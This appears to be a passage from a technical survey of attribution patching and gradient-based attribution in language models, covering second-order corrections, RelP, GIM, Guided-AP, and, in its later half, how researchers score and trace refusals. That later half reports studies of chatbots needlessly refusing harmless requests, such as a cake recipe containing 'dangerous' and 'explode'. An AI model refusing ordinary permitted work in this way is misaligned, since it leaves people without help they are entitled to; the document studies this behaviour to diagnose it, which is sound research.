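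The correction is fast only if it is computed for many heads at once. Computing it for a single head takes two backward passes, which is more work than the one forward pass needed to test that head exactly. Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian product for all heads together and extracting each head's part. But that product also includes interactions between heads, which aren't part of the effect of patching one head alone.

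The score s = ab, with a = 0.1 and b = 2, shows the difference if a and b belong to two separate components. Setting only a to 0 lowers the score by 0.2, which is exactly the first-order estimate. The joint Hessian product combines the change in a with the change in b and adds ½ × (−0.1) × (−2) = 0.1, so the corrected estimate is −0.1. How much such interactions matter depends on the model. If the figures in the table above came from joint products, the errors suggest that these interactions do not spoil the correction on the indirect-object task.

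Zhang and Wang also propose saving work by correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. On GPT-2 Small, they report 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. However, computing the reliability score already requires the second-order term, which is the one-step correction. Flagging therefore saves work only if the next step takes more computation than that, as the five-step correction or an exact test does.

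### Whether the error comes from later layers

Kramár and colleagues trace a large share of the missed components to the softmax right after the queries and keys. Zhang and Wang argue instead that most of the error comes from the network's later response to the patch, and that fixes aimed at a single nonlinear step are therefore incomplete.

Part of this disagreement comes from where they patch. Zhang and Wang replace a head's output, which the head computes after its softmax, so the error can come only from later layers and not from that softmax. Kramár and colleagues also patch queries and keys, whose effects pass through the softmax, so both explanations can be right.

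For neurons, Zhang and Wang's case is weaker. They found that the curvature of the whole network with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. But the formula they tested, ½f″(z)δ², omits the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. By the chain rule, the local part of the error is the formula multiplied by that slope, so we should expect a poor match even if the activation function causes the whole error.

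In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% for neurons patched before their activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. The later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the error from patching before the activation function seems to arise in that function.

Zhang and Wang's comparison with rival methods is inconclusive. They left AtP\* and RelP, a method based on relevance propagation, out of their main table because they work at a different level of detail. A supplementary test on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M includes AtP\*. The median error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with the one-step correction. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\* because no official code existed. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose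 "activation region changes", which is not what Kramár and colleagues' method does. The test also patched head outputs, where recomputing the head's own softmax cannot improve the estimate.

Tanyel and Ayvaz provide some independent evidence about later attention. In six small models, they replaced the whole residual-stream vector at thousands of combinations of layer and token, with and without holding all later attention weights fixed. With the weights fixed, 90% of the total effect remained, so changes in later attention carry only about a tenth of the effect of this kind of patch. This does not show how much of the estimation error those changes cause, because the gradient's error could lie mostly in that tenth.

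### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It computes them with a backward pass that treats parts of the computation as constants, including the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer, and the factor by which GELU multiplies its input. GELU's slope in this pass is its output divided by its input, which is its average slope from zero to the current input. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

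For some components in the indirect-object task, RelP's estimates matched activation patching much better than the gradient's did. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the gradient. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 points.

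Holding the attention weights constant makes the estimate more stable, but it ignores any effect that works by changing those weights. A query influences the output only through attention weights, so RelP would give the query in the softmax example an attribution of exactly zero. This matters little for MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, the components that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested. Recomputing the softmax is better for queries and keys.

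GIM, a method by Joakim Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through softmax instead. When one attention weight falls, the others rise to keep the sum at 1, which can compensate for the loss and make the gradient understate a component's importance. GIM removes the gradient term responsible. In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. But in their supplementary test on Pythia-410M, it lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, not to estimate individual effects accurately. They also say that EAP-GP, which is designed to reduce the effect of saturation, improves the faithfulness of circuits.

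### Learning the error from a few exact tests

A researcher can also correct the estimates without knowing what causes the errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposes a method called Guided-AP, based on the observation that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Guided-AP first runs exact tests on a small sample of components, some with large estimates and some with small ones. It then adds the sample's median error to every untested estimate and uses the remaining exact tests on the components with the largest estimates.

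They applied this to neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact tests in each layer of 14,336 neurons. Across three tasks, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same running time testing only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

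The correction helps mainly with the many small effects. Testing the neurons with the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten most important ones, so someone who wants only those gains little from it.

When a task has many prompts, Guided-AP can also learn each component's average error from a few of them and add it to the component's average estimate over the rest. For attention heads on factual completion, this correction cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without exact tests on the remaining prompts. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they learned the errors from prompts on which each head's estimate was large.

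### The gradient at the midpoint

Attribution patching takes the gradient at the original activation. Taking it halfway between the original and the changed activation removes the second-order error without computing a Hessian, because the curvature terms from the two halves cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a patch replaces a whole state, the remaining error is third-order in the size of the change.

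For example, the function t³ rises by 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. Its slope at the midpoint is 0.75, so the midpoint estimate is 0.25 too low. The slopes at the two ends are 0 and 3, and their average is 1.5, which is 0.5 too high, twice the midpoint error.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found nearly the same ratio in language models. Their test sets included each pair of prompts in both orders, so averaging the starting gradients over a set was the same as averaging the slopes at both ends. They patched the final state from which the model computes its logits. Across 13 models, the midpoint error and the starting-point error had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero, with a median ratio of −0.52. The median midpoint error was small, ranging from 0.05% to 3.8% across models.

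However, only a normalisation and a linear layer remain between that point and the output, so little can still saturate. In the softmax example, the midpoint between gaps of 10 and −10 is 0, where the slope is 0.25. The midpoint estimate is therefore −5, while the actual change is −1, so the estimate now reflects the query's effect but is five times too large.

The midpoint gradient also does not save computation when many heads must be tested separately. Each head has its own midpoint, which requires a forward and a backward pass, whereas patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. The midpoint gradient is more useful for comparing many directions within a single state, because one gradient works for all of them. But the second-order error cancels only when the patch replaces the whole state, so estimates for individual directions are less accurate.

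## Refusal scores and the words of a prompt

In the indirect-object task, a model's answer is a single name, so the difference between two logits captures it well. Refusal is a property of a whole reply and can be worded in many ways, so a differentiable score for it is usually only a proxy. The studies of prompt words below concern needless refusals, where a chatbot turns down a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

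### Turning refusal into a number

The most direct measure of refusal would be the share of sampled replies that refuse. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure in *EVOREFUSE* to find harmless prompts that models refuse. They sampled ten replies to each prompt, and a separate classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be a refusal. But backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling step, because a small change in the model's input either leaves a sampled word unchanged or replaces it with another.

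The probability of one complete reply is differentiable, but it is a poor measure of refusal in general. For the test prompts that Wu and colleagues produced, the average log-probability of the model's reply was −43.55, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. Researchers therefore use simpler proxies.

| Proxy | Score | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | log p("I can't") | A switch to another way of refusing |
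| First token | logit of "I" minus logit of "Here" | Answers that happen to begin with "I" |
| Internal state | h · r | Harmful-sounding content that the model would still answer |

The log-probability of "I can't" is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* adds the probabilities of two versions of the phrase, because the apostrophe can be straight or curly.

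The difference between two first-token logits needs only one position and avoids the ambiguity of a single logit. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of score with "I", as in "I am sorry", and "Here", as in "Here are the steps", though it subtracts probabilities instead of logits. The choice of tokens matters because "I" also opens replies such as "I recommend", and many answers begin with neither word.

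The last proxy doesn't depend on the wording of the reply. It takes the model's internal state h at one layer and projects it on a refusal direction r, which is the average state on harmful prompts minus the average state on harmless ones, scaled to length 1:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

This definition contrasts two kinds of prompt rather than two kinds of reply, so a high projection could mean only that the prompt resembles a harmful one. Models don't always refuse harmful prompts. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts in the evaluation data.

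### How closely "I can't" tracks refusal

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, published in June 2026, evaluates the "I can't" score. The researchers generated full replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and used a language model and human reviewers to identify the refusals. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the 3,516 refusals.

On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly drawn refused prompt scored higher than a randomly drawn answered one 76.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The score puts about one such pair in four in the wrong order, which is a lot for a proxy for refusal.

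These figures also provide little evidence about needless refusals. The model refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts (about 66 of 5,500), so about 98% of the refusals in the data were responses to harmful requests.

The log-probabilities that the paper reports are also puzzlingly low, even for prompts that the model refused. A regression fitted to these scores best separated refusals from other replies at a predicted value of about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. An opening that the model uses in most of its refusals should be far more likely than that. Before computing any gradients, a user should check that the phrase has a reasonable probability on prompts that the model refuses, because the gradient for an almost impossible phrase may not reflect how the model chooses between likely openings.

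Even with reasonable probabilities, a refusal score based on a single opening can give a word's attribution the wrong sign. Suppose a model opens with "I can't" with probability 0.5 and with "I'm sorry" with probability 0.3, and otherwise answers. Changing one word of the prompt shifts these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6. The chance of a refusal rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but log p("I can't") falls from −0.69 to −1.20. Adding the two probabilities before taking the log-odds corrects the sign, since the log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.20.

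No list of openings can cover every case. *Beyond Over-Refusal* has a separate category for partial refusals, which includes replies that begin by refusing and then answer the question.

### From embeddings to words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a prompt of 16 tokens has 65,536 input values. Gradient-based attribution reduces these to one number per token as follows:

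1. Run the model on the prompt and compute the refusal score s.
2. Run one backward pass to get ∂s/∂eᵢⱼ, the derivative with respect to number j in the embedding of token i.
3. Multiply each derivative by eᵢⱼ, the number itself.
4. Add up the products for each token: Aᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ · ∂s/∂eᵢⱼ.

If a word consists of several tokens, we can add their attributions. Some researchers skip the multiplication and report the length of the gradient vector instead. The two methods can rank words differently, as in this invented example with two numbers per embedding.

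| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | (2, −1) | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| cake | (1, 1) | (−0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 | −0.7 |
| recipe | (0.5, 2) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.41 | 0 |

"Cake" ranks first by the length of the gradient. That length measures how fast the score could change if the word's embedding moved in the direction that affects the score most. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word encourages or discourages refusal. The product ranks "dangerous" first and shows that "cake" counts against refusal. But it gives "recipe" zero, because the contributions from the two numbers in its embedding, 0.2 and −0.2, cancel.

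### Baselines that are not words

The baseline for gradient times embedding is the zero vector, which is not a word and which a model never receives in ordinary use. Other baselines are possible, and the choice can change the answer even if the score is linear in the embedding. With the gradient from the table, the attribution to "dangerous" is:

| Baseline | Embedding of the baseline | Attribution to "dangerous" |
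|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | (0, 0) | 1.4 |
| Padding token | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.34 |
| Mask token | (3, 0) | −0.1 |
| The word "bold" | (0, 1) | 1.8 |

Each attribution is correct for its own comparison, but only the last compares two prompts that a person might type. Padding tokens fill short inputs up to a common length, and models normally ignore them, so their embeddings may have no useful meaning. Models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, have mask tokens, but Llama models do not.

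The zero vector causes a further problem in models that rescale each token's vector to a standard length before attention and MLP layers, as Llama models do. For example, suppose the score is s = 3e/√(e² + 0.0001), where the embedding e is a single number, currently 1. The score is about 3 at e = 1 and 0 at e = 0. But the rescaling makes the slope at e = 1 only 0.0003, so gradient times embedding is also 0.0003. Integrated gradients with 50 evenly spaced points, the last at the input, gives only 0.68, because 89% of the rise happens before the first point. Real models are less extreme because the original embedding also passes to later layers without rescaling. The usual check on the total would reveal the error.

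Most points between two embeddings are not words. Halfway between a zero baseline and the prompt, every token has half its usual embedding, and the model never saw such inputs in training. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, choose a path that passes close to real words. For each token, they pick nearby words in the embedding space as intermediate points, then adjust these points so that every number in the embedding moves from its baseline value to its actual one without reversing direction. The adjusted points are usually not words themselves. Sanyal and Ren reported better results than integrated gradients in removal tests on sentiment classifiers built from BERT and similar models. But all the tokens move at once, so a point on the path still resembles a string of loosely related words instead of a sentence.

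*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time from the baseline to its actual embedding and keeps the rest of the text intact, which makes the intermediate inputs more realistic. By completeness, a word's total attribution (before any rescaling) equals the score for the original text minus the score with that word replaced by the baseline, so two evaluations of the model give it exactly, without gradients. Computing the path is useful only for finding the attribution to each number within the embedding.

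Changing one word at a time also gives redundant words a score of zero. For example, if "dangerous" and "explode" are each enough to trigger a refusal, changing only one of them has no effect. Ordinary integrated gradients can divide the credit between them.

### The words behind needless refusals

Wu and colleagues produced 582 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 65% of them. To find out which words were responsible, they used the model's loss on a refusal reply as the scalar output and measured the size of its gradient at each token. One prompt asked for a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, and those two words had especially large gradients. Across the whole set, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" often ranked highest.

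They also rewrote some prompts by hand, and the model answered the new versions.

| Refused request | Word changes in the version that the model answered |
|---|---|
| A cake recipe for a party | "dangerous" to "bold", "explode" to "burst" |
| Spiciness in a dish | "overpower" to "impress" |
| A test at school | "bomb" to "fail" |

Changing the flagged words changed the refusal in these examples. After the change, the gradients in the cake request were largest at harmless words such as "recipe" and "cake".

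Three hand-picked examples can't show how often this works, and anyone asked to make the prompts sound safer would probably have picked the same words without seeing a gradient. The cake example changes two words together, so it doesn't show whether both mattered. Chance may also have affected the results. For this analysis, Wu and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to refuse unsafe requests, and they sampled replies at temperature 1, so the same prompt could be refused once and answered the next time.

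*Beyond Over-Refusal* concludes that needless refusals come mainly from shortcut learning, in which a model reacts to sensitive words and neglects the harmless context. That is plausible, but a large gradient at a word does not show that the model ignores the other words. The paper includes a harmless prompt about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights and a matching unsafe prompt about strangling a person. A model that answered the first and refused the second would be using the context, yet "strangle" might have the largest gradient in both.

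*Beyond Over-Refusal* compared attribution methods on a larger scale. Its benchmark contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, each annotated with the words likely to cause a refusal. The researchers applied three methods to Llama-3.1-8B and checked how often the highlighted tokens matched the annotated words. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76, and feature ablation 0.71. The paper does not state which baseline it used for integrated gradients. Feature ablation masks or removes one token at a time, so redundant trigger words could explain why it came last, but the paper does not test this.

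These accuracies measure how often the highlighted words match the ones people expect to cause refusals. The researchers did not remove the highlighted words to see whether the refusal score fell. They did use the words SHAP flagged to try to reduce needless refusals, either by telling the model to ignore those words or by having a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid them. The table shows the share of prompts that two of the four models answered.

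| Model and type of prompt | Original prompt | Instruction to ignore flagged words | Rephrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, safe | 86.8% | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, unsafe | 28.5% | 30.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe | 91.6% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe | 68.5% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

Acting on the flagged words made needless refusals less common, and rephrasing nearly eliminated them in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the paper does not compare this with rephrasing that ignores the attributions, so it's unclear how much the attributions contributed. Both models also answered slightly more of the unsafe prompts. The flagged word in an unsafe prompt may be a good reason to refuse, and an attribution doesn't show whether it is.

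### Testing attributions by changing the text

How well an attribution agrees with human annotations may be almost unrelated to how faithful it is. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the two for three language models on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For every model, the correlation between an attribution's overlap with human-marked words and its success in a removal test was below 0.04 in absolute value.

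To test the attribution, they keep the highest-ranked 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and measure how much of the original score remains. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The attribution's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so an uninformative ranking would get about 50%.

The result depends on how they alter the other tokens. In one of their examples, a model gives a short film review a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. If they keep only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and delete everything else, the score is 0.72, so the two words retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. If they replace the other words with words from other reviews, the score is 0.61, and the share drops to 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

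Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four classification tasks. For attributions based on attention weights, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the win rate exceeded 55% in 5 of 28 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts but lower ones on long film reviews, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves very unnatural text.

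In 18 of 56 deletion comparisons, the attribution did worse than randomly chosen tokens. Most of these attributions came from gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the meaning. These failures would have been easy to miss without the random tokens for comparison, because removing almost any text changes a model's output.

Another problem is that in some tests the attribution scores determine how much text is kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines soft removal tests, which use each token's attribution score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping its embedding. The tests set the other embeddings to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, so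 it can look more faithful without ranking the tokens any better.

For example, suppose method A gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and method B gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but A keeps 2.7 words on average and B only 1.97. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a common target. If the target is B's average, 0.4925, then α is 2 for A and 1 for B. The two methods then have identical scores, so they get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test over a range of targets and summarise the results as an area under a curve.

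With this correction, their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only the important words. The test still sets embeddings to zero, so the model receives inputs that aren't text.

The experiments in these two papers don't test refusal directly. Deleting words from a chatbot's prompt can also garble the request, and the model may respond with a clarifying question instead of a refusal. The refusal score would then fall even if the deleted words had nothing to do with the refusal. Replacing words with neutral ones, as Wu and colleagues did by hand, avoids most of this problem.

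A researcher could make their rewrites systematic for a short prompt. The cake request has 16 words, which form 120 pairs. The researcher could replace each pair with neutral words, sample ten replies to every version, and check whether replacing "dangerous" and "explode" prevents more refusals than replacing the other pairs. This would require 1,200 replies, but it would measure refusal directly, without a proxy or a gradient.

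### Features and layers behind a refusal

Proxies also cause problems when researchers attribute refusal to a model's internal components. Yeo and colleagues looked for the causes of refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B among the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few feature vectors drawn from a large set. Attribution patching on the first token of the reply often selected irrelevant features. Yeo and colleagues blame the scalar output, because a single token cannot accurately identify a refusal and is "merely a proxy loss".

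Their solution combines two of the proxies. In each layer, they first keep only the ten features whose vectors are closest to the refusal direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces about a million features to 320. They then estimate the remaining features' effects with attribution patching and keep the 20 with the largest. To compare selection methods, they changed the strength of the selected features and judged the full replies. Attribution patching alone did much worse than the combination. Choosing features by direction alone worked for Llama but not for Gemma.

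The first step can discard a feature that helps cause a refusal. A feature that responds to a word such as "explode" may cause the refusal only through later layers, and its own vector may point in a different direction, so the method would drop it before estimating its effect. This matters little for finding a short list of features close to the refusal itself, but more for tracing a needless refusal back to the prompt.

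Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared two ways of attributing the logit of a refusal token to layers. Direct logit attribution multiplies each layer's output by the vector that the model uses to compute that token's logit, so it includes only the layer's direct effect. Gradient times activation also includes effects that pass through later layers, though only to first order. In Sarvam-30B, a model with layers numbered 0 to 18, the two methods gave these values:

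| Component | Direct logit attribution | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, layer 17 | −3.0 | near 0 |
| MLP block, layer 18 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Attention, layer 18 | −2.0 | −8.9 |

Each MLP block in this model consists of many specialised networks, and each token uses only a few of them. Both methods find that the last layer's MLP block promotes refusal and that the layer's attention opposes it. Kompella and Mahajan treat this agreement as support for the result. The support is weak for the MLP block, because only a normalisation and the final linear step follow it, so its direct and total effects should nearly coincide.

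In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gradient times activation assigned −10.2 to attention in layer 40, while direct logit attribution assigned it almost nothing. Seven more layers follow layer 40, so attention there likely affects the logit indirectly, through those layers. Where the two methods agree, their agreement is not evidence of whether the chosen token is a good proxy, because both explain the same logit.

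Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use gradients to learn a ranking of components instead of reading it off a single gradient. Each of n components has a score sᵢ, which starts at 0. A training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k between 1 and n − 1.
2. Give each component a weight αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c makes the weights sum to k.
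3. Run the model with each component's activation replaced by αᵢ times its own value plus 1 − αᵢ times its value on a contrasting prompt.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the scores so that the model's original behaviour is better preserved.

Because the budget varies, training gives the most important components a high weight even when k is small. The method is named after Russian dolls because the smaller selections fit inside the larger ones.

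Arora and colleagues prove that the first step is closely related to integrated gradients. While every score is 0, every weight is α = k/n, so each component is mixed with its contrasting value in the same proportion. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at component i times the difference between the component's two values. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to sᵢ is then α(1 − α)(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ is the average of gᵢ over all components. Averaging over random budgets therefore gives a centred form of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path most heavily. Later steps also take into account which other components the model has kept.

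The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a task, while the next best entry scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the others with their contrasting values, and compares the resulting logit difference with that of the whole model. A selection that reproduces the whole model's logit difference exactly gets 1. The score is roughly an average over selections of different sizes, so 5.6 means that the selected components typically produced a logit difference several times larger than the whole model's. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and favours large selections. They therefore introduce a second measure, based on how often a selection still ranks the right answer higher, and report strong results on that too.

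The benchmark covers tasks such as arithmetic and identifying indirect objects, where the answer depends on a single token, so it doesn't show how well a learned ranking would work for a property of a whole reply. The method also needs training on many pairs of prompts and produces one ranking for the whole set, so it is not designed to explain a single needless refusal. If a researcher trained it on the log-probability of "I can't", the ranking would show which components preserve that opening, but it would miss refusals that open differently, as an ordinary gradient does.
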